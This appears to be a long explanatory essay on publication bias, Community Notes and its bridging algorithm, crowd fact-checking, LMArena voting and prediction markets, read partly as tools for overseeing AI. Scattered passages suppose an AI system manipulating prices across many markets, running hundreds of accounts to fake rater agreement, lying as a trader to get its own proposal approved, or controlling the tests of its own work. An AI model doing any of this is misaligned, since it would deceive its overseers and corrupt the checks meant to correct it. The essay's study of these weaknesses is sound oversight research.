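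Even a careful reader of such a literature can become confident in a false claim. Suppose the reader gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and knows that tests come out positive 80% of the time for true claims and 20% of the time for false ones. The reader should then multiply the odds by four for each positive result and divide them by four for each negative one. Ten published tests of the false claim will typically include seven positives and three negatives, which multiply the odds by 4⁴, or 256, and leave the reader 97% sure that the claim is true. More research makes this worse, because each new batch of ten published tests will typically have a similar mix of results and raise the odds again.

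The reader's only error was to treat the published tests as a fair sample of all the tests. Under the same filter, about 98% of published tests of a *true* claim would be positive, so three negatives out of ten should have made the reader doubt the claim. Someone who allowed for the filter would find these ten results about 180 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. The sceptical furnace buyer reasoned the same way about a missing certificate, but that buyer knew what the seller could have shown. Nissen and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't estimate how strong the filter is in their own field.

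This can happen without anyone lying. The effect on the reader is the same as in the sleeping-pill example, but no single person chose which trials to leave out. An AI system that answers questions by summarising published papers would reproduce the bias, and an honest debater who could quote only published evidence might lose to an opponent defending the false claim.

Nissen and colleagues find that true and false claims separate more readily if results that contradict a claim become easier to publish as it approaches acceptance. That condition seems plausible, since a study that contradicts a textbook is more newsworthy than one that contradicts an obscure paper. All four replications that Hardwicke and colleagues studied were published, but they mostly didn't reach the people citing the original studies.

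### Retractions and organised fraud

A retraction should be more effective than a failed replication, because the journal withdraws the paper and there is less to argue about. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite evidence that papers receive significantly fewer citations after a retraction. But Hardwicke and colleagues cite earlier work that found some favourable citations continue. Researchers often work from a copy they saved years ago or take the reference from somebody else's bibliography, and neither source shows that the journal has withdrawn the paper.

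Fraud adds results to the record without anyone running a test. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications, and they have no reason to fabricate dull results. In the example with the 5% error rate, the honest literature contained 50 positive tests and 95 negative ones. Adding 50 fabricated positives would raise the share supporting the false claim from 34% to 51%. Each fabricated paper requires an investigation to remove, and a mill may need only an afternoon to produce another.

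### Reforms and fields that correct themselves

Researchers have responded with reforms that fit the model quite closely. Preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, lowers the false-positive rate by making it harder to try many analyses and report the one that worked. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before anyone knows the result, so negative findings are as publishable as positive ones. The table applies the formula to both reforms and shows the share of published tests that support a false claim.

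| | 10% of negative results published | 30% published | All published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible analysis (20% false positives) | 71% | 45% | 20% |
| Fixed analysis (5% false positives) | 34% | 15% | 5% |

Neither reform is enough by itself, but publishing the negative results does more good than fixing the analysis. Publishing even some of them would help.

It is less clear how much the reforms have achieved in practice. SCORE's papers date from 2018 or earlier, and the Center for Open Science notes that journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an attempt to rerun the analyses in 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the final dataset, teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles and at least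 partly reproduce 91%. Starting from the raw data, they could fully reproduce only 28%, and they couldn't reproduce the results of 37%. The problems arose in the steps between the raw data and the final dataset, such as excluding participants and constructing variables. Researchers can also use their discretion in these steps to steer the result, so critics still can't check everything that matters, though they can check much more than they could ten years ago.

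Other reforms try to get corrections to the people who need them. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* offers a browser extension that shows known replications next to a paper in search results, and a plug-in that flags them in a researcher's reference library. The project has also registered a randomised trial of notifying preprint authors about relevant replications. This looks like an easy fix for a large part of the problem, given how few papers mention a failed replication.

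There is also a reasonable argument that science can tolerate many false papers. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates a system in which researchers replicate only the findings that attract interest, roughly the top 10% by citations. Nearly 40% of psychology articles get five citations or fewer in their first three years, so replicating every finding would waste effort on claims that few people use. But replicating the popular findings helps only if people then stop relying on the ones that fail, and a 14% decline suggests that most don't.

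Some claims get tested because other people's work depends on them. Nissen and colleagues describe how biologists established that an enzyme called Dicer starts RNA interference, a process that cells use to silence genes, by cutting RNA into short pieces. The first evidence came from fruit flies. Other laboratories then tested different parts of the claim in yeast, worms, plants, mice and people, and their results were consistent with one another. If Dicer didn't cut RNA, much of that work would have failed, even though the researchers wanted it to succeed. By contrast, a marketing paper can cite ego depletion in its introduction and get the same results whether or not the effect exists.

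Being able to run experiments in a laboratory doesn't ensure that errors get corrected, though. Tyner and colleagues note that replications in preclinical cancer biology have had results similar to those in the social sciences. A likely reason is that failures stay private. When a student can't get a published experiment to work, the supervisor may blame the student, and the next researchers to try it won't hear about the failure.

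Fields that correct errors quickly therefore probably have later work that depends on the claim, failures that other people can see, and an agreed way to tell whether the claim or the critic is at fault. Mathematics is unusually strong on the last of these. Keller and Klein withdrew their paper when somebody found the flaw in their proof, instead of arguing that the critic had used a different method. This comparison is partly conjecture, because the citation studies cover psychology and economics, and nobody has run the same analysis on mathematics or molecular biology.

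Debate between AI systems would solve one of these problems, because the judge reads the criticism alongside the claim and can't overlook it the way most readers overlooked the ego depletion replication. Debate wouldn't settle whether the critic's test was the right one. A debater defending a false empirical claim could make the same argument as the 45 defences that Hardwicke and colleagues counted, and a judge with no expertise in the field would have little basis for assessing it.

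## Community Notes and crowd fact-checking

Twenty judges without expertise could do better than one, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. Fact-checking is a good test of this because researchers can compare a crowd's verdicts with those of professionals. On X, a crowd also decides which corrections other users see.

### Lay panels and professionals

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers averaged the lay ratings over panels with equal numbers from the left and right.

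The professional fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69). All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. Fact-checkers may agree more on whether a statement is true than on how misleading it is. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Washington Post and PolitiFact agreed almost completely on the basic truth of Donald Trump's statements, but only moderately on how deceptive they were.

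When laypeople could see who had published an article, the average rating of a panel of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of the three fact-checkers. This was not significantly below 0.62, the correlation between individual fact-checkers. With 22 people it was 0.66, significantly above. These comparisons slightly overstate the crowd's performance, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them. If the three were equally variable, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies about 0.57 with a typical individual. So the panel of 22 agreed with a fact-checker nearly as well as another fact-checker did, which is still impressive for people who had read a few lines and looked nothing up.

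Given one article that most of the fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a panel of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% when the fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74 to 78% when they hadn't. Larger panels did little better.

One likely reason is that people make the same mistakes. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n raters is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 26 raters are worth about 4.3 independent raters, 1,000 are worth 5.0, and no crowd is ever worth more than 5. The same limit would apply to a vote among debate judges with a common blind spot. (The fact-checkers' own disagreements also limit how well any panel can match them.)

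### How X decides which notes to show

Allen and colleagues chose who rated what, and the participants worked alone. Neither is true of Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, which began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. It works as follows:

1. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
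3. Every hour, a program fits a statistical model to all the ratings and gives each note a score.
4. If the score is at least 0.40 and the note passes some further checks, X shows it under the post to everyone.
5. The decision can change as ratings come in, until X locks it two weeks after the contributor wrote the note.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model. The predicted rating of note *n* by rater *u* is

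μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is how generous this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint, is positive when they match and negative when they clash. The model infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without being given anyone's politics, and the result closely tracks left and right. The note's score is i_n, the helpfulness left over after the model has allowed for generous raters and matching viewpoints.

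Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right. Two notes each get 50 ratings, 40 from the left and 10 from the right:

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | −0.5 | 0 |
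| Note's score, i_n | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For note A, the model must predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right, so 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0. Solving these gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5. For note B, it must predict 0.8 for both camps, which gives i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0. In this simple case, the score is the average rating the note would have received from equal numbers of each camp, minus μ, so a camp can't change the score just by supplying more raters.

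The real model also penalises large values, and it penalises the score five times as heavily as the viewpoints, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. The penalty also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to score highly. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that it has roughly the effect of adding nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with k ratings that would eventually score r currently scores about r × k/(k + 9). Note B would therefore need 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while a slightly less popular note with an eventual score of 0.5 would need 36.

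### Agreement between camps

Ranking notes by agreement among people who usually disagree is called bridging. It favors true notes because partisans tend to make opposite mistakes. Suppose that raters approve 90% of true notes that suit their side and 40% of true notes that don't, while for false notes the rates are 70% and 10%. Two raters from the side that a note suits will both approve it 81% of the time if it is true and 49% if it is false, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is true. Two raters from opposite sides will both approve it 36% of the time if it is true and 7% if it is false. Their agreement is stronger evidence because it is about five times as likely if the note is true.

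The drawback is that 64% of the true notes fail. The advantage also disappears when a false note suits both sides or relies on a mistake that both sides make, because both raters then approve it 49% of the time again. Bridging selects for notes that opponents can both accept, which favors accurate notes but may also favor bland ones.

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with a simpler rule that selected notes if at least 84% of raters found them helpful. In a survey of Twitter users, notes chosen by the simpler rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while notes chosen by bridging made them 41% less likely. But the researchers also used this survey to choose among algorithms, so the 41% figure is probably a bit high. In their next survey the reduction was 26%, though that survey included notes that scored too low for Twitter to display. Bridging more clearly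 improved how well the notes were accepted. Republicans found its notes about 10 points more helpful than those chosen by the alternatives.

### What notes achieve, and what they miss

Notes reduce engagement with a post once people see them. In a randomised test on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues found that people shown a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite later studies by Slaughter and colleagues, who found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and by Chuai and colleagues, who found a 62% reduction in spread. The notes also seem to be accurate, at least on medical questions. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, cite a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines that judged 97% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines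 are a favourable case, because contributors have plenty of authoritative material to cite.

Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect on retweets or likes when the feature expanded. A plausible reason is that notes appear too late. Laprevotte reports that they typically appear after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If a note cuts the remaining reposts by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the post's total reposts.

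Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that only 13.6% of posts with a proposed note had received a displayed one by January 2025. Preventing 9% of the reposts on that 13.6% would reduce reposts across all posts with a proposed note by about 1%, assuming that posts with and without displayed notes are equally popular. A study of the whole platform could easily miss an effect that small.

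X shows about 9% of the notes contributors propose, on average 26 hours after the post. For notes that get a verdict, the median time to get one was about six hours from September 2025 to March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, so some very slow notes probably pull the average up.

Many of the others lack ratings more than support. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undisplayed notes that had failed only on their score. A third of them would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day. He proposes displaying a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong on eight measures as the evidence for several notes X has already shown. When he applied this rule to X's past data, it added about 36,000 notes, and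 a sample of raters graded them about as highly as the notes that only X's rule displayed.

More ratings won't get a note shown if one camp rejects it. In October 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the US midterm elections had no note (eNCA, *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, law enforcement officials and fact-checkers all disputed it, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed. Readers may wrongly take a missing note as a sign that someone has checked the post. An overseer who used bridging would need to distinguish "no consensus" from "no problem found".

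### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but people still rate them. Miller and colleagues report that a year later, X was showing 86% more notes per day. In June 2026, X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of the company's Grok model, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, but used only 22% of the ratings. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings if a second model predicts that the note will fail.

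Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human contributors were satisfied with the AI's notes. It could also mean that no human would have written notes on those posts anyway.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best comparison with human writers. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and submitted 1,614 notes. Politically neutral raters were about 10 percentage points more favourable to its notes than to human ones, though the advantage was smaller among strong partisans, especially on the right. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts. This was partly because the AI could start only after users had flagged a post, so its notes collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated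 every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

These results measure what raters liked. X trained one of Community Writer's models on what people had previously found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that it predicts raters will dislike. Some of the checks concern sources, but the system is mainly optimized for approval. That is fine as long as raters notice errors, but it doesn't discourage errors they miss. Because one system writes half the displayed notes, its mistakes could recur across thousands of posts.

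Other platforms are adopting the method. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites Meta's figures of 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes in the US after a year and a half. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes about 6% of proposed notes. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, whereas a "false" rating from Meta's fact-checkers did. In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. In its *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the Oversight Board urges Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work.

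### Voting on AI answers

Crowds also rate AI systems directly. On LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Voters don't see each other's votes, which helps keep them independent. But the site has no answer key, and someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may struggle to tell which model got it right.

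The site's 2024 blog post *Does Style Matter?* measured how much style affected the votes by adding differences in length and formatting to the statistical model that produces the ratings. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. If two models were equally strong, an answer whose length advantage over its rival was one standard deviation above average would win about 56% of the time. After the correction for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena later made the corrected ranking its default.

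Some long answers are better because they contain more useful information, and the correction removes that benefit too. It also leaves in the effects of anything nobody has thought to measure, such as flattery or unjustified confidence.

Bridging would remove biases that divide raters, such as party loyalty, because the model can attribute them to viewpoint, but it would not remove biases that raters share. If people on the left and right both prefer longer answers, the model would count that preference as helpfulness and give longer answers higher scores.

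Developers can also tune models to win votes. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on LMArena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower, and LMArena tightened its rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published the same month by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. Testing many variants and publishing the best can raise a score by luck alone. If 27 equally good models each get a rating with a random error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is.

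### Shared misconceptions, copied opinions and coordinated raters

A crowd does worst when most people share a misconception, as on the four-card problem. One remedy is to pick the answer that is more popular than people expect. Suppose 60% of a group think Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 80% of the group to agree with them. The other 40% know it is Canberra but know the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say Sydney. On average, the group predicts that 76% will say Sydney. Only 60% do, so Canberra is "surprisingly popular", and the method picks it. When Drazen Prelec and colleagues tested the method in 2017, it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

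X uses a related idea. According to *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to its public documentation, a note needs a higher score if "incorrect" ratings are surprisingly common among raters who the model predicted would not give them. The method depends on some people knowing the truth and knowing that others don't, so it can't help when everyone is wrong.

Copying is a separate problem, because it makes people's errors correlated even when they started with different opinions. In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. Platforms can reduce this effect by hiding other people's votes until each person has voted. In the original version of Community Notes, Twitter published ratings only after 48 hours and judged raters' reliability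 by their early ratings, which they couldn't have copied from the published data. Raters whose early ratings matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time lost their influence.

That filter depends on the outcome being right. Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings in which some raters deliberately marked down notes they knew to be helpful. The filter caught most of these raters when they were rare. But when about 12% of raters did this consistently, they changed the outcomes used to judge every rater, and the algorithm stopped showing any helpful notes. A coordinated group of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress notes favouring one side. Even when no raters acted in bad faith, the algorithm suppressed over 40% of helpful notes in simulations with realistic rating patterns.

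These results come from simulations, which may not capture safeguards X has since added. But the weakness is plausible, because contributors on X choose what to rate and tend to rate notes they disagree with. Laprevotte also cites research showing that accounts can fake agreement between camps by first building suitable voting histories. This takes a person some patience, but an AI system could run hundreds of such accounts.

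Choosing the raters at random, as Allen and colleagues suggest, is a stronger defence. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 contributors are working together. If all of them rate a note that 200 honest people have rated, they easily outvote the honest raters. A random panel of 26 would contain one or two of them on average, and the chance that they would form a majority is practically zero. Random selection doesn't make the honest raters more knowledgeable, though, or correct mistakes they all share.

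## Prediction markets

A prediction market lets better-informed people bet more and pays them if they turn out to be right, whereas a vote gives someone who has worked out the answer no more influence than someone who is guessing. On the four-card problem, where a majority vote would nearly always be wrong, a market could get the right answer if the few people who solve it were sure enough to keep betting against everyone else.

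Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a bridge opens by June is trading at 60 cents. An engineer who knows that a vital part is late puts the chance of that at 20%. She can sell contracts for 60 cents each and expect to pay out an average of 20 cents. Her selling pushes the price down, and she can expect a profit on each sale until the price reaches 20 cents. She may run out of money or become unwilling to risk more before then, so the price reflects what traders believe, weighted by how much they are able and willing to bet.

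### What a false price costs

The engineer also needs someone to trade with, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. The economist Robin Hanson's solution, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, was a market maker that is always willing to trade and sets its price by a formula. The logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007) analyses in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, works as follows. If the market maker has sold *y* contracts that pay 1 for "yes" and *n* that pay 1 for "no", the price of the next "yes" contract is

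e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

The operator chooses *b*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. If the market starts with no contracts, traders have paid a total of b × ln((e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)) / 2).

Take b = 100 and an event with a true probability of 0.5, which is also the opening price. A manipulator who wants the price to read 0.8 has to buy 138.6 "yes" contracts, which cost 91.6. They pay out half the time, so they return 69.3 on average, and the manipulator loses 22.3. That loss is b times the divergence between the true probability and the false one:

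0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223.

Someone who knows the true probability can now buy 138.6 "no" contracts for 47.0, which moves the price back to 0.5. These contracts also return 69.3 on average, so the buyer gains 22.3. On average, the manipulator's loss goes to whoever corrects the price.

The operator pays for this arrangement, but can lose at most b × ln 2, or 69.3, however many people trade. The expense seems worthwhile. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that, in a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, markets with this kind of market maker were more accurate than markets where people traded only with each other. The advantage was largest when there were few traders.

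A manipulator loses far less by distorting the price slightly than by distorting it a lot. Pushing the price to 0.95 would lose the manipulator 83, but pushing it to 0.55 would lose only 0.5. Other traders could expect to earn no more than 0.5 by correcting the smaller distortion, so they have little reason to do so.

### Betting on replications

Markets on whether published findings will replicate are a good test, because the traders are researchers and a new experiment settles each question. Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first large set in 2015. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2018) covered 21 experiments from those two journals. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these two sets with two other projects. All four projects used Hanson's logarithmic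 market scoring rule. The pooled analysis counted a market as right if its final price was at least 0.5 and the finding replicated, or if the price was below 0.5 and the finding didn't replicate. The projects also surveyed the traders about their beliefs before trading began.

| Project | Findings | Markets right | Surveys right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 70% | 58% |
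| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 73% | 66% |

The researchers could clearly predict replication to some extent, since they did better than always predicting failure, which would have been right about half the time. It is less clear that a market was needed to collect their predictions, because prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes and average survey answers had one of 0.56. Both overestimated how many findings would replicate. The average price was 0.63, but only about half the findings replicated.

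Later studies make the market's advantage look even smaller. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* set each market's opening price from the original study's p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. The opening prices were right 76% of the time, the final prices 69%, and the average survey answers 72%. The sample was small, so the drop from opening to final prices may be due to chance, but trading didn't noticeably improve the prices. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, where prices determined which of 41 studies the researchers would replicate, prices and survey answers had a correlation of 0.90.

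The same seems to be true outside science. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, traders in geopolitical markets were asked to state a probability with each trade. A suitably weighted average of these probabilities was at least as accurate as the market price, and combining the two was more accurate than the price alone. The weighting matters because a simple average gives a careless forecaster as much influence as a good one.

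P-values may explain much of the researchers' success. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports a project in which 39 people bet on 22 new hypotheses. These hypotheses had no original studies, so the bettors had no p-values to go on, and neither the market nor the survey predicted the results well. The project was small, but the explanation is plausible. Paying people to be right doesn't help much if none of them has any relevant evidence, which could easily happen when they are judging whether an advanced AI system's answer is correct.

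### Attempts to manipulate prices

Early studies suggested that prediction markets resist manipulation. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a reason to push the price up. Prices stayed as accurate as before, because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied past attempts to manipulate US election markets, where politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look like winners. They also placed 15 bets of their own on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 presidential race. Prices moved but soon returned close to where they had been.

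*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) points out weaknesses in this evidence. Laboratory studies use artificial questions and can run only a handful of markets, nobody knows what historical prices would have been without the manipulation, and 15 bets on two related markets are too few to show much about lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site where people trade mainly for reputation and for winnings they can give to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or do nothing.

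The effects were still visible 60 days later, although other traders undid part of each change, mostly in the first week. A follow-up in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results. Prices were harder to manipulate when a market had more traders and more activity, and when another site had a market on the same question.

The small size of the pushes probably explains some of this. Manifold's pricing formula differs from Hanson's, but correcting a 5-point error there also earns very little profit. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that traders learn from the price. Someone who sees a market at 55% instead of 50% may reasonably suspect that an earlier buyer knew something, and so leave the price alone. This is more likely when traders have little evidence of their own.

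Manipulation is a problem for oversight because a market on whether an AI system's technical claim is correct would probably have few informed traders and no outside estimate to compare with the price. A dishonest system could also move the prices in many markets by small amounts. The cost of moving a price grows roughly with the square of the change, so moving ten markets by 5 points each costs much less than moving one by 50.

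### Polymarket and Kalshi

Most of the new evidence comes from the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares their prices for the 2024 US elections with forecasts from poll-based models. Both exchanges were more accurate than all of these models in the national presidential race, and Kalshi was also more accurate in the state and Senate races.

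This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the races were not independent. Donald Trump won all seven swing states, so a forecaster who leaned slightly towards him everywhere would have beaten a neutral one seven times for a single reason. The markets also did worse on some questions. Betting on FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecast of which party would control the House of Representatives would have earned 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi's prices and 40 cents against Polymarket's. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were also inaccurate.

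*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and found that the same price can correspond to different probabilities, depending on the topic, the time left and how much people are trading. An overseer could correct for this with enough past questions of the same kind, but not on a new kind of question.

Wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves or an accomplice to make a market look busy, makes it harder to tell which markets deserve trust. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) looked for the most obvious cases in 600 Polymarket markets and found that they made up 0.97% of trading in the median market and 22.2% in the worst. These figures are lower bounds because the search misses rings of several accounts. The paper also cites estimates of 25 to 70% from analyses of whole networks of accounts on unregulated cryptocurrency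 exchanges, where the incentives to fake trades are different. Wash trades needn't change the price, but people use trading volume to judge how reliable a price is, so fake volume can make an easily manipulated market look robust.

### Whoever settles the question

True claims have an advantage in these markets only because of resolution, the step at which somebody settles the question and the bets pay out. Usually this is easy. Polymarket, for example, settles bets on a basketball game by the result on the league's website (QOSHE, *When Prediction Markets Can't Agree on Reality*, 2026). Other questions depend on what a word means or on whom people believe.

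Polymarket refers disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote on the outcome. Voters who side with the majority gain at the expense of those who don't. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April paid out as "yes", though there was no agreement. One holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. That July, token holders decided that President Zelensky had not worn a suit, although many news organisations had described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit. Traders had bet over $200 million on that question.

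A trader who expects a market to be resolved wrongly can make money by betting on the wrong answer. Suppose traders know that a proposed drug is toxic, but expect the panel that settles the question to call it safe 90% of the time. The price of "safe" will go to 0.90. With b = 100, an honest trader who pushed that price down to 0.10 would lose about 176 on average, nearly eight times what the manipulator lost in the earlier example. If an AI model that kept making the same errors settled the question, traders would learn to bet on those errors too.

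Replication markets have this limit too. Their prices forecast whether a particular study will pass a particular test, and the tests differ. Many Labs 2 required a p-value below 0.0001, while the other three projects required one below 0.05. The right price for a weak but real effect could therefore be high under the looser rule and low under the stricter one.

Sometimes the person a market is about also decides how it resolves. Manifold users open markets on their own goals, such as going to the gym three times in a week. They control the outcome, usually report it themselves, and can trade in the market. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that prices in these markets overestimate how often people succeed. The study is about people's goals rather than lies, but an AI system that reported on its own work, or controlled the tests of it, would be in a similar position to these users.

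### Markets that settle themselves

Some questions may never get a trustworthy answer, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime. A simple way to run a market on such a question is to stop trading at a random time and pay each contract at the closing price. This removes the protection that true claims had in the first example. If the manipulator pushes the price to 0.8 and it stays there, the 138.6 contracts that cost 91.6 pay 110.9, a profit of 19.3. A trader who corrects the price loses 19.3 if the manipulator pushes it back to 0.8 before the close.

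Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful version. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each state a probability once. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The final forecast, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from *p* to *q* earns

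r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For example, a trader who moved the market's forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.26 if it is 0.3. The last few traders get a flat fee instead, because too little new evidence arrives after their forecasts.

The final trader's forecast is used in place of the true outcome because that trader has seen everyone else's forecasts. Someone who honestly reports 70% should expect the final forecast to average 70%, since later evidence could push it either way. They might still be tempted to exaggerate, because the formula pays more when the final forecast is both confident and close to their own. But each later trader adds evidence, which reduces the exaggeration's effect on the final forecast.

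The number of later traders needed to limit the effect of a false report depends on how much each of them knows. If each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula guarantees that 45 later traders are enough to limit the report's average effect on the final forecast to one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149.

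Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no trader can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Other equilibria include everyone repeating the opening forecast, which would earn them nothing, and everyone swapping "yes" and "no".

The proof also requires traders to be fully rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and have clues that are independent once the true answer is fixed. Independence is the hardest of these to achieve with AI traders. A hundred copies of one model have mostly the same training and blind spots, so the hundredth copy adds little evidence. If they share a misconception, the final forecast will contain it, and the market will pay the traders who expressed it.

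Traders must also have no outside interest in the answer. Paying the last traders a flat fee removes their financial reason to lie, but an AI system among them could still lie to get its own proposal approved. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the last trader is extremely powerful and that opening such a market to anyone would be tricky. An overseer could reserve the final places for people it trusts, but they would need enough evidence of their own to outweigh the earlier trades.

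Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments but don't report any. Simpler self-resolving markets have been tested a few times, including in a laboratory experiment that Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reported in *Self-resolving information markets* (2018). A later experiment, reported by Ahlstrom-Vij in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that self-resolving and ordinary markets were almost equally accurate. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), its participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and so few passed a comprehension check that they may not have understood how the two kinds of market differed.

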